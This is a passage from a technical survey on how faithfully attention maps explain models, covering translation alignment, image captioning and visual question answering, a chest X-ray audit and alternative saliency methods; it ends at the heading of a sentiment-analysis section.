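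The low correlations with leave-one-out do not show which method is most faithful. On the long IMDB reviews, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores did only about half as well in the deletion test as either LRP variant. Leave-one-out scores are probably a poor guide there because long reviews are redundant.

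## Machine translation: comparing maps with word alignments

Translation is a good test of attention maps because nearly every translated word has an identifiable source, so the maps can be checked against word alignments marked by hand. Hand-marked test sentences and alignment programs already existed because alignments had practical uses long before attention, such as moving a hyperlink to the right words of a translated page. Much of the research compares attention maps with two of these programs, GIZA++ and fast-align. Both learn from large collections of translated sentences which words tend to appear together.

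### Two early examples

In the English–French grids of Bahdanau and colleagues, most of the weight runs along the diagonal, because most words come in the same order in both languages. The weight left the diagonal when the network translated *European Economic Area* as *zone économique européenne*, which reverses the word order. It fell on *Area* for *zone*, then on *Economic* for *économique* and *European* for *européenne*.

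In another grid, *the man* becomes *l'homme*. A conventional alignment links *the* with *l'* and *man* with *homme*. But *the* can become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the word that follows. When the network produced *l'*, it put weight on both *the* and *man*. The map therefore differs from the alignment where the aligned word alone would not have been enough to translate correctly.

Bahdanau and colleagues picked three of the four sentences at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words, all of them in the network's vocabulary. That is better than choosing the best-looking maps, but four grids are too few to show how often the weights are wrong. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, points out that one of the grids links *said* almost as strongly to a full stop as to *dit*.

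### Alignment error rate

People cannot mark a reference for the weights themselves, since nobody can say whether *l'* should put 0.6 or 0.7 on *the*. Researchers usually reduce the map to simple links instead, keeping only the source word with the largest weight for each output word. They then compare these links with the human ones using the alignment error rate (AER), which Franz Och and Hermann Ney introduced in 2000. Annotators mark unambiguous links as sure and doubtful ones as possible. If $A$ is the set of links from the map, $S$ the sure links, and $P$ the sure and possible links together, then

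$$\mathrm{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

Suppose a network translates *the man slept* as *l'homme a dormi*.

| Output word | Source word with the largest weight | Human link |
|---|---|---|
| l' | man | the (sure) |
| homme | man | man (sure) |
| a | slept | slept (possible) |
| dormi | slept | slept (sure) |

The map has four links, of which two are sure and three are at least possible. The annotator marked three sure links, so the error rate is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 2/7, or about 29%. The error comes entirely from *l'*, and it would be the same whether the network put 0.51 of its weight on *man* and 0.49 on *the*, or all of it on *man*.

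Luong, Pham and Manning were the first to score attention this way over a whole test set, in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015). The set contained 508 English–German sentence pairs. A human alignment applies only to one particular translation, so they forced their networks to produce that translation word by word and recorded the attention weights. The error rates ranged from 34% to 39%, close to the 32% of the Berkeley Aligner, an established alignment program.

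The network that scored 39% computed its weights from the decoder's state alone, without comparing it with any source word. Position may therefore account for much of all these scores. Agreement with the alignment also did not track translation quality. Combining eight networks gave the best translations, but their joint alignment error rate of 34% was no lower than that of the best single network.

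### When the map and the alignment disagree

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) had six existing systems produce their own translations and used fast-align to link the output to the source.

| Direction | Largest weight on the aligned word | Share of all weight on aligned words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
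| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In the German-to-English example that Koehn and Knowles printed, every alignment point appears to be off by one position. The system translated well, and they knew of no intuitive explanation for the shift. The weights may have belonged to the neighbouring output word. At each step a decoder takes in the word it has just produced and predicts the next one. Luong and colleagues mention in a footnote that, for most of their networks, they assigned the weights to the word taken in rather than the word predicted. Moving every row of such a map by one would recover the alignment, but a reader who did not know about the shift would misread the alignment of almost every word.

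The fast-align alignments used as the reference in this comparison also contain errors. *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment* (Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero, 2019) reports an error rate of 28.4% for fast-align on German-to-English sentences with human alignments. Some of the mismatches in the other five systems may therefore be fast-align's mistakes.

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, describes attention weights as often erratic compared with traditional alignments. Some of the disagreement depends on the part of speech. In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017), Ghader and Monz used human alignments to measure how much weight a German-to-English network put on the aligned words. The share was 54% overall, with 73% for numerals, 68% for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles such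 as *off* and *up*.

The network predicted verbs better than nouns on average, even though its attention followed the alignment less closely for verbs, which suggests that weight outside the alignment is not simply an error. How closely the weights followed the alignment also had little correlation with how well the network predicted verbs, while the correlation was higher for nouns. When the network predicted a verb, 16% of the weight outside the alignment went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, objects and subjects. These words can all help to choose a verb's form or meaning, and Ghader and Monz conclude that the network needs them.

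This is plausible, but they did not remove the subjects or adverbs to see whether the verbs changed. Verbs may be easier to predict for other reasons, such as the English words already produced. Another 14% of the stray weight went to punctuation, which probably doesn't help much in choosing a verb.

Forced translation can also create false errors. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) gives a German sentence that opens with *Herr Kommissar*. The reference translation begins with *Commissioner*, but the model's own translation begins with *Mr*. If the model put its largest weight on *Herr* at this step, the test would count that as wrong, even though *Herr* is the right source for the word the model was about to choose.

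### Which transformer layers align

Averaging all of a transformer's cross-attention maps produces poor word alignments. Zenkel and colleagues got an error rate of 66.5% this way for German to English, and in the example they plotted, most of the weight fell on the final punctuation mark. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg, Peitz and colleagues, 2019) averaged the heads within each layer instead. The table gives the error rates.

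| Language pair | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 90.0% | 91.0% | 94.5% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 56.3% | 55.8% |
| Romanian–English | 92.9% | 93.6% | 92.0% | 37.5% | 33.4% | 48.4% | 38.6% |
| English–French | 80.7% | 81.7% | 73.4% | 20.5% | 17.0% | 37.9% | 23.2% |

Garg and colleagues suggest that the early layers mainly represent the translation so far and that the later ones retrieve information from the source. Kobayashi and colleagues offer a different explanation, which resembles the one-word shift. When their decoder had just taken in *a* and was about to produce *student*, the early layers put most weight on the German *ein* and the later ones on *Schüler*. They therefore scored each layer against both the word just taken in and the word about to be produced. The lowest error rate was 29.8%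 for the word just taken in, in layer 2, and 47.7% for the word about to be produced, in layer 4 or 5. The early layers in the table probably looked so poor because Garg and colleagues paired those layers' weights with the wrong word.

Kobayashi and colleagues then used norm-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it applies to. This lowered the best error rates to 25.0% for the word taken in and 41.4% for the word produced. On the same language pair, fast-align and GIZA++ had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The improvement came mainly from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which often had a large weight but a short vector.

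Choosing a single head by the same measure was less reliable because it could fail when the same network design was retrained. Kobayashi and colleagues trained the network five times from different random starting points and each time chose the head with the longest weighted vectors on average. Its alignment error rate, measured against the decoder's input word, was between 23.6% and 25.7% in four of the networks and 77.5% in the fifth.

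Further training can also weaken the alignment. Garg and colleagues trained a larger English-to-German model on 5.2 million sentence pairs. The alignment error rate of its second-to-last layer was lowest in the fifth pass through the data, at 42.7%, and had risen to 66.5% by the end of training, even though the finished model translated well.

### Training a head to align

Since attention does not reliably produce alignments by itself, Garg and colleagues trained one head in the second-to-last layer to do so. They added a penalty to the usual training objective:

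$$L=L_t+\lambda L_a,\qquad L_a=-\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}G_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

Here $L_t$ is the ordinary translation loss, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head puts on source word $j$ for output word $i$, and $G_{ij}$ is the weight it should put there. $I$ and $J$ are the numbers of output and source words. If an output word has one aligned source word, its penalty is −log 0.8 = 0.22 when the head gives that source word a weight of 0.8, and 2.30 when the weight is 0.1. The constant $\lambda$, which they set to 0.05, keeps the alignment penalty from dominating training.

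The target alignments came at first from the model's own second-to-last layer, so no human had to label any words. Training on these targets reduced the German–English alignment error rate from 32.6% to 25.4%. Giving the head access to the whole translation, including the word to align, lowered it to 20.2%. With targets from GIZA++, the error rate fell to 16.0%, below GIZA++'s own 18.9%.

A map from this head is weak evidence of how the model translated, even though it looks like an excellent explanation. Garg and colleagues trained only one head to align words, so the model could still rely on the others. That head also aligns using the finished translation, whereas the model translates using only the earlier words of it, so the weights on the map are not the ones that helped produce each word. In their larger German-to-English model, the alignment error rate fell from 66.8% to 17.5%, while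 the translation quality score stayed at 33.1. A map that agrees with a reference alignment therefore shows which words correspond, and that is enough for moving a hyperlink, but it does not show what caused the model to choose a word.

Zenkel and colleagues tied the weights more closely to a prediction. They added a layer on top of a finished translation model and trained it to predict each output word from only a weighted sum of source vectors, so it could predict well only by weighting the relevant source words. They then adjusted the weights in three small steps to make the known output word more probable. The merged alignments from both translation directions had an error rate of 21.2%, against 21.4% for GIZA++. When they started from random weights instead, the rate was 61.3%, and different starting points led to different alignments. The explanation still applies only to the extra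 layer's prediction, which the translation model does not use.

### Weight on the end of the sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied the effect of the misplaced weight in a German-to-English transformer. In the layer that aligned best with the words produced, 60.6% of the alignment errors were of three kinds, all involving too much weight on the end-of-sentence marker or the final punctuation mark. In each of five trained networks, at least one of these two tokens had a value vector close to zero, but which one varied between networks.

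The end of the source sentence is thus an attention sink through which the network can regulate how much it uses the source. When most of the attention weight falls there, cross-attention adds very little, and the next word depends mainly on the words already produced.

To check this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added slight random noise to the source words, then separately to the earlier words of the translation, and measured how much the probability of each output word varied. In a sentence containing *ladies and gentlemen*, the probability of *gentlemen* depended heavily on the earlier English words, especially *ladies*, while the attention weights at that step fell largely on the end of the source sentence. The model writes the name *Burtone* in three pieces. The first depended almost entirely on the source, and the later ones also depended on the pieces before them.

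The same pattern appears across the test set. More than half of the attention weight falls on the final tokens for 49.1% of prepositions, which can often be predicted from the preceding words, compared with 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numerals. Together with the results of Ghader and Monz, this suggests that attention departs from the alignment for prepositions because they often depend little on the source, and for verbs because they depend on several source words. The comparison is only suggestive because the two teams studied different kinds of network.

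Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the weights align words poorly but largely explain the model's predictions. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that the weights, read together with the value vectors, indicate how much the model drew on the source at a given step. The weights do not establish which source word decided the output, and the researchers did not test whether changing them would change the translation. Still, the map for *gentlemen*, though wrong as an alignment, shows that the model was mostly continuing its own phrase, which a perfect alignment would have hidden.

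The correct source word often has the largest weight once the final tokens are excluded. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on those tokens to zero and took the largest remaining weight, the error rate fell from 47.7% to 39.3% for the word the decoder produced and from 29.8% to 23.5% for the word it took in.

### Large language models that translate

A large language model that has only self-attention divides its attention weight among the source sentence, the instructions and the translation so far, because all of them are in the prompt. In *AlignAtt4LLM*, Fuxa and Macháček (2026) measured this split in Gemma-4 E4B, an open model from Google. During translation, only 17% of the weight fell on the source text and 81% on other parts of the prompt. Anyone who wants an alignment has to use only the source part of the map.

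The choice of heads matters as much as it did in older models. Fuxa and Macháček used GPT-5-mini to align words in sample translations, then scored each of Gemma's 336 heads by how often its largest attention weight on the source fell on the aligned token. They kept the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair.

| Translation from English into | Best 8 heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
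| German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |

They used these heads to translate speech while the speaker was still talking. Gemma drafts the next few words, and the system accepts them one by one until the largest attention weight falls too far beyond the source words already heard. With a delay of about two seconds, this method clearly beat the standard system supplied for comparison in German and Italian, but results in Chinese were mixed. The better alignment helped only modestly. When a German test used all 336 heads instead, translation quality was almost the same and the delay rose by only a tenth of a second, not counting the extra computing time.

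Reference alignments made by language models also need checking. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared two models as aligners and found that 13 of the top 15 heads for Chinese were the same with either one. But in a human check of 50 English–Chinese examples, the aligner sometimes linked text to the wrong source passage. Two aligners that make the same errors would still lead to the same heads.

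Some of this newer work also switches heads off to test whether translation depends on them. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found a small set of aligning heads in every language model they studied, and largely the same heads served different language pairs. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect, so the models depend on the aligning heads when they translate. But the experiment does not show that each output word depends on the source word with the largest attention weight, because removing a head also removes everything else it passes on.

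Translation also depends on heads whose maps look nothing like an alignment. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) traced which components affect the output and found that some heads concentrate on the source words, others put sharp spikes of weight on a language name or a colon in the prompt, and others spread their weight evenly over the context. *Translation Heads* (2026), which covers 20 translation directions, finds distinct, small sets of heads for writing in the right language and for preserving the meaning. A map drawn only from the aligning heads would show where *chat* came from, but it could leave out the heads that made the model answer in French.

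## Image captioning and visual questions: comparing maps with the right region

Annotators can draw a box around the object that a caption word names, or mark the area someone needs to see to answer a question about the picture. Researchers can then check whether the attention map falls there. The marked region is a less exact reference than a word alignment, because a network may produce *surfboard* partly on the evidence of the sea around it. A map that extends outside the box may therefore still be right about what the model used.

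### One map for each word of a caption

The network in *Show, Attend and Tell* computes new weights over its 14 by 14 grid before it produces each word of a caption, and passes the weighted average of the cells' vectors to the decoder. The weights depend on the words already produced as well as the picture, so the map for *frisbee* is partly determined by the preceding words, "A woman is throwing a".

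That is the "soft" version. A "hard" version picks one cell at random, using the weights as probabilities, and passes on only that cell's vector.

Two details of the soft version affect what its maps mean. The first is a penalty added during training:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{196}\Big(1-\sum_t\alpha_{ti}\Big)^2$$

Here $\alpha_{ti}$ is the weight on cell $i$ for word $t$. The weights for a ten-word caption sum to 10, so the penalty is smallest when each cell gets about 10/196, or 0.05, over the whole caption. Some of the background may therefore get weight because training rewarded even coverage. The second detail is a gate, like those in newer language models, that scales the weighted average. When the gate is close to zero, the word depends little on the image, even if the map highlights a clear region.

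*Show, Attend and Tell* also shows maps for wrong captions, such as "A woman holding a clock in her hand" and "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". For the same two photographs, the hard-attention version's captions mentioned a donut and a man in a suit holding a remote control. The paper suggests that the maps give some intuition for why the mistakes happened. If the weight for *clock* covers whatever the woman is holding, a reader will suppose that the network found the right place but misidentified the object, whereas if it covers the wall behind her, the reader will look for something clock-like there.

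This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but the paper did not test any hypotheses by changing the picture. The decoder also uses the previous word and its own state, so the second *hat* may depend more on the phrase "a hat and a" than on any part of the photograph. The network would produce an attention map for that word either way.

### How much weight falls on the object

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, replaced such examples with a measurement. They used Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes for each caption's noun phrases. Their score is the share of the attention weight that falls inside the box. If the cells in the box have weights of 0.12, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.12, the score is 0.54. A phrase of several words gets the score of its highest-scoring word. For comparison, attention spread evenly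 over the picture would score the fraction of the picture that the box covers.

On 1,000 test photographs, they first forced the network to produce the human captions, which gave 14,566 noun phrases. The average score was 0.38, compared with 0.32 for attention spread evenly. They then let the network write its own captions and kept the 909 phrases that also appeared in a human caption of the same picture. The average score rose to 0.52, compared with 0.40 for evenly spread attention. These phrases are a favourable sample, since a phrase that matches a human caption is probably correct.

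Object size makes a large difference. The last column of the table shows results for a network that Liu and colleagues trained to put its attention weight inside the boxes.

| Size of the box | Even attention | Ordinary network | Network trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Large | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

For small objects, the ordinary network put twice as much weight in the box as uniform attention would, but three quarters of the weight still fell outside. For large objects, a score of 0.81 is only slightly above the 0.74 that a uniform map would score.

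Training on boxes also improved the captions slightly, from 20.1 to 21.0 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions. For the ordinary network, the third of captions with the best-placed attention scored 28.1, and the third with the worst-placed attention scored 25.4. Captions thus tended to be better when attention was better placed, but simple pictures with one obvious object could produce both.

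### Regions that people chose to unblur

A box marks where an object is, which may differ from what a person needs to see to answer a question. To record what people need, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred picture, a question about it and the correct answer, and asked them to sharpen just enough of the picture for someone else to answer. A second group answered from the partly sharpened pictures and got 78.7% right, compared with 80.0% from the originals, so the sharpened regions held nearly everything a person needed.

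Das and colleagues reduced both human and model maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells in each map, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They tested two question-answering networks and a saliency program that predicts where people look when they view a picture without a question to answer. The last column leaves out every human map that correlated positively with a plain bright spot in the centre.

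| Map | Correlation with human maps | Without centre-weighted human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention, question level | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Free-viewing program | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Another person's map | 0.62 | not reported |

The free-viewing program matched people twice as well as the networks did, even though only the networks were given the question. It did so by favouring the centre of the picture, where photographers put things and questioners find things to ask about. Without the centre-weighted maps, the networks did better than the program, but only slightly better than chance.

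Das and colleagues concluded that the networks did not seem to look at the same regions as people. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because the networks answered about 60% of questions correctly and may have relied on cues that no person would choose to sharpen. The centre effect is a more lasting lesson, because any map that favours the middle of the picture will seem to agree with people.

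### Bright patches in the background

In most current vision-language models, a vision transformer turns image patches into vectors, and a language model processes them in one sequence with the question. Attention maps from either part can have bright spots on patches unrelated to the question.

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They found that about 2% of patches ended up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and that these patches appeared as sharp peaks on attention maps. The patches lay mostly in uniform areas of background. They began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

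Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on these vectors to find out what they contained. The long vectors had lost much of their local information, and a classifier could identify a patch's position from them only 23% of the time, compared with 42% for ordinary patches. But they contained more information about the whole picture. A classifier could name the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79% accuracy from a single long vector, compared with 17% from an ordinary one. The researchers infer that the model reuses patches with little content as storage.

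A bright patch over empty sky can therefore correctly show where the model got its information about the aeroplane. The heatmap is misleading because it displays that attention weight over the sky.

The proposed remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the picture. When Darcet and colleagues retrained models with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches and the maps became smooth. One register was enough, though they used four. A program that finds objects using the model's internal vectors scored 55.4 on one benchmark with DINOv2, up from 35.3 without registers, but its score fell slightly with another model, OpenCLIP. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets a similar effect without retraining by editing the neurons that create the long vectors. With either method, a map of only the patches leaves out the attention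 that goes to the registers.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found attention sinks in the second part, the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same background patches received heavy attention whether the word was *knife* or *cup*. The vectors for these patches had extreme values in two fixed entries. The beginning-of-text token, which is the usual sink in the underlying language model, has extreme values in the same two entries. Researchers can therefore identify sink patches from these values instead of judging by eye whether the patches look relevant.

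Performance hardly changed when Kang and colleagues blocked the text from attending to the sink patches, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random patches. The sinks' weighted vectors were also short, as with BERT's separator. So these patches seem to pass very little to the text, unlike the storage patches in DINOv2, even though both kinds appear in the background and look alike on a map.

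Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the weight on sink tokens to the other image patches, in selected heads that attend mainly to the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language skills, from 31.1 to 33.7. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce answers, so the weight on a sink token can matter to how a head works even if the token's content is irrelevant.

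### A few heads that find the object

Averaging the attention over all the heads of a vision-language model gives a sparse and noisy map, but some individual heads mark objects precisely. In a second paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for these heads in ten models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They took the attention from the last token of a description, such as "third from right", to the image patches.

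They first discarded heads that put little weight on the picture as a whole. For the rest, they marked every patch with above-average weight, grouped touching patches into blobs, and computed the spatial entropy

$$H=-\sum_i P_i\log P_i$$

where $P_i$ is the share of the marked patches that belongs to blob $i$. One blob gives an entropy of 0, and three equal blobs give log 3, or about 1.10. For each of 1,000 pictures they noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and in the end they kept the three heads that came up most often.

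Neither criterion uses the correct location, so the test isn't circular, as it would be if heads were chosen because their maps looked right. Kang and colleagues drew a box around the area the three heads marked and counted it as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. On the RefCOCO validation set, LLaVA-1.5-13B got 87.2% right, compared with 89.5% for Ferret-13B, a model trained specifically to locate objects, and 65.0% for the best earlier method without such training.

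A tidy map can highlight the wrong object, so accuracy fell to 67.4% when Kang and colleagues chose the three tidiest heads separately for each picture. On the related task of outlining the object, using five heads instead of three lowered the average score over the ten models from 67.1 to 58.9.

The maps may also help to explain failures. When LLaVA-1.5-13B had to find the third banana from the right, the head's map covered both the third and the fourth. Kang and colleagues interpreted this as difficulty in pinpointing the position. This is one example, and they did not test whether the model's answers depended on the heads by switching them off. In an experiment with comic strips, Gandikota and Bau redirected answers by steering selected heads, which shows that such dependence is possible.

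### The right region and the wrong answer

Several teams have found that when a model answers wrongly, its attention is often on the right region, so attending to the right region is not enough to produce the right answer.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) measured how strongly four models concentrated their attention on the box containing the answer in TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. The concentration was well above chance in most layers and similarly strong whether the model answered correctly or not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports the same pattern for the deeper layers of vision-language models on another dataset. The models sometimes refused to answer or described things that were not there, even though these layers attended to the correct evidence.

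*ConFoThinking* (2026) examined models that output the coordinates of the relevant region before they answer. When the coordinates were wrong, attention in the layers that combine text and image was still stronger on the correct region than on the one the model had output. The paper suggests that the model produces the coordinates in later layers, where attention has moved away from the correct region.

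*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) offers memorised knowledge as an explanation for some of these errors. Its pictures contradict common knowledge, with altered flags and car logos and animals with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered details while answering, and simple classifiers could recover the correct information from the vision encoder, but the model still answered wrongly.

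Suppose such a model says that a three-legged dog has four legs, and its attention map highlights the legs. The model may have used the legs and miscounted, or it may have answered from its general knowledge of dogs, so that its attention to the legs made no difference to the answer. The map is the same in both cases. A deletion test, which covers the legs and repeats the question, could tell them apart.

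A well-placed map can also mislead when the answer is correct. A model could say that a dog has four legs without counting them, because most dogs do, yet a map centred on the legs would look like proof that it had counted. These studies show that well-placed attention is weak evidence that a region affected the answer, but not that models ignore the regions they attend to. The maps are also a poor way to detect errors, since a user who trusted every answer with a well-placed map would accept many wrong ones.

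### An audit on chest X-rays

Few researchers who offer attention maps as explanations test them this closely. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and January 2024 that explain attention-based models, mostly models for language alone or for language with images. The explanations were most often based on attention, and their evaluation was largely unsystematic, without consistent or robust methods.

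Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied several tests to the same medical models. They mainly studied MedGemma-4B, in its original form and in two fine-tuned versions, one with five layers changed and one with all 34 changed. They also tested the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked the models whether a finding, such as an enlarged heart, was present.

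They began with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 X-rays. They averaged the attention from the last text token over all heads in layers 10 to 20 and kept the top tenth of the patches. They compared the coverage of the radiologist's box with that of a shifted copy, a random box far away and a random box of another size. In the original MedGemma, the radiologist's box had the lowest coverage, at 0.037, against 0.042, 0.052 and 0.048 for the others. Other choices of layers gave the same pattern.

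The kind of map people usually draw clearly fails here. But the test averages over heads, and Kang and colleagues found that averaging hides the few heads that locate objects well. The audit did not try selected heads, which might have done better.

Next, Sadanandan and Behzadan used finer outlines that radiologists had drawn on 643 X-rays. They measured how often a map's brightest point fell inside the outline, and what share of the map's total weight was inside it. As a control, they ran Grad-CAM on two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays. No map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its weight inside the outline, and Qwen3-VL's brightest point never fell inside it.

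MedGemma's maps differ less from the classifiers' maps than the audit's summary suggests. In the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, the brightest point of attention was inside the outline in 42.9% of cases, and 21.4% of the attention weight fell there. For DenseNet121, one of the classifiers, the figures were 37.5% and 20.9%. On this test, the best MedGemma maps were about as good as the control.

The last test measured how much each patch affected the model's answer. The researchers covered the 256 patches of each X-ray with grey, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. They then compared the resulting map of effects with the attention map. The table gives the rank correlation between the two maps and the share of each that lay inside the radiologist's box.

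| Model | Correlation | Share of effect in the box | Share of attention in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, five layers tuned | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, all layers tuned | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

MedGemma depended on the marked region more than its attention map would suggest. Qwen3-VL put a fifth of its attention in the radiologist's box, but covering patches there had little effect, so a reader of its map would overestimate how much the model relied on that region. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but this means little because the model gave the same answer without the picture 99.1% of the time.

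The negative correlations are small, and on a second set of X-rays the three MedGemma models had correlations between +0.05 and +0.06. The safer conclusion is that attention in these models carries very little information about which patches matter, rather than that it reliably marks the wrong places. Other methods, including rollout and integrated gradients, did no better on the first set. The reference may be part of the problem, because an enlarged heart covers many patches and hiding one leaves the rest visible.

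Every vision-language model whose attention the audit examined failed at least one of the three tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the classifiers passed all three, but they report classifier results only for the outlines and a separate insertion test. In that test, restoring patches in the order set by DenseNet121's map scored 0.690, against 0.666 for a random order. The difference was statistically significant but no larger than the largest differences, in either direction, among the vision-language models.

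They also tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray model whose attention between text and image is inaccessible. They compared the effect of covering the radiologist's box with that of covering a random box of the same size. Covering the radiologist's box had a much larger effect on one dataset, but there was no clear difference on the other. This test needs no heatmap, and it shows that a model can rely on the right region for some images and not for others.

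### Alternatives to the attention map

Token Activation Map (TAM), a method from 2025, maps how strongly each image patch activates a word the model has generated. It does this by passing the vector at each patch through the model's output layer, which normally turns vectors into word scores. The map is therefore specific to the answer, but the method needs access to the model's internals and an answer in words.

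*AnswerMap* (2026) needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. It cuts the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether the thing in question is there. Each cell where a row and a column cross gets the probability of "yes" for the row times the probability for the column. A row with 0.9 and a column with 0.8 give 0.72, while the same row and a column with 0.1 give 0.09. The map takes 16 runs of the model, whereas covering each of the 64 cells in turn takes 65, including one run on the full picture.

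The paper compares methods on Qwen3-VL-4B using two tests. In the agreement test, the model points to an object, and the score is the probability that the map ranks that location above a random one. The deletion test measures how often the model's correct answers change when the map's top eight cells are painted grey. "Gradient-weighted attention" is the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues.

| Map | Agreement | Answers changed by deletion |
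|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.65 | 48.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 36.8% |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 18.8% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2% |

Attention from the best layer did worse than chance at matching where the model itself pointed, but deleting the cells with the most attention changed twice as many answers as deleting random cells. Attention therefore contained some information about what the model used, though much less than the alternatives. As in the medical audit, these attention maps come from whole layers or from rollout, so the comparison does not cover the few heads that locate objects well.

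The agreement test checks one output of the model against another, which favours AnswerMap because its map is also built from the model's answers about where the object is. The deletion test is stronger evidence, and AnswerMap beats simple covering on it by less than five percentage points. When the relevant objects are at the top left and bottom right, AnswerMap wrongly highlights the other two corners as well, because two rows and two columns get high probabilities. Because the model answers new questions about isolated strips, the map shows where the model can recognise something, which may differ from what it used when it had the whole picture.

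Instead of looking for a better map of an existing model, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, train the model so that its map falls in the right place. Their "attention" is a Grad-CAM heatmap, computed from gradients, and most of their models are image classifiers. For each training picture, they use an outline of the object to compute the average heat inside it, $\alpha$, and outside it, $\beta$, and add a term to the usual classification loss:

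$$L=L_{\mathrm{class}}+\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$$

The training loss falls as more of the heatmap's heat lies inside the outline. For a vision transformer trained on photographs of pets, the overlap between heatmap and outline on new pictures reached 80.2%, compared with 3.2% when the training used rough regions from another model instead of the outlines. The training rewards this overlap, so a high score is unsurprising. Hundal and colleagues also report a gain of more than 35% over recent work in faithfulness, which measures how much the highlighted regions influence the decision. Classification was as accurate as before or better.

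The gain in faithfulness matters more, because a model could learn to produce well-placed heatmaps without relying on the object. This is harder with Grad-CAM than with the translation head that Garg and colleagues trained to align words, because Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the gradient of the class score. But the method needs object outlines for the training images, and its maps explain only the retrained model.

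## Sentiment analysis: experiments that change the weights

An attention map over a film review is easy to believe because a few charged words usually give the sentiment away. Most reviews contain several words that would look equally convincing, so if the label is "negative" and *waste* has the most weight, readers can easily assume that this word explains the label. Some reviews contain both positive and negative words. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which *great*, *too* and *bad* had the most weight.

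Sentiment classifiers became the main test case in the dispute over attention as explanation, partly because the ones in use around 2019 were simple. Most were bidirectional LSTMs, networks that read a text forwards and backwards and produce one vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a probability that the review is positive:

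$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp\big(c\cdot\tanh(Wh_t+b)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big(c\cdot\tanh(Wh_k+b)\big)},\qquad \hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Training sets the values of $W$, $b$, $c$ and $\theta$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. With one layer and one head, the network has only one attention map. An experimenter can also replace the weights $\alpha_t$ while keeping everything else fixed.

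### Different weights, same prediction

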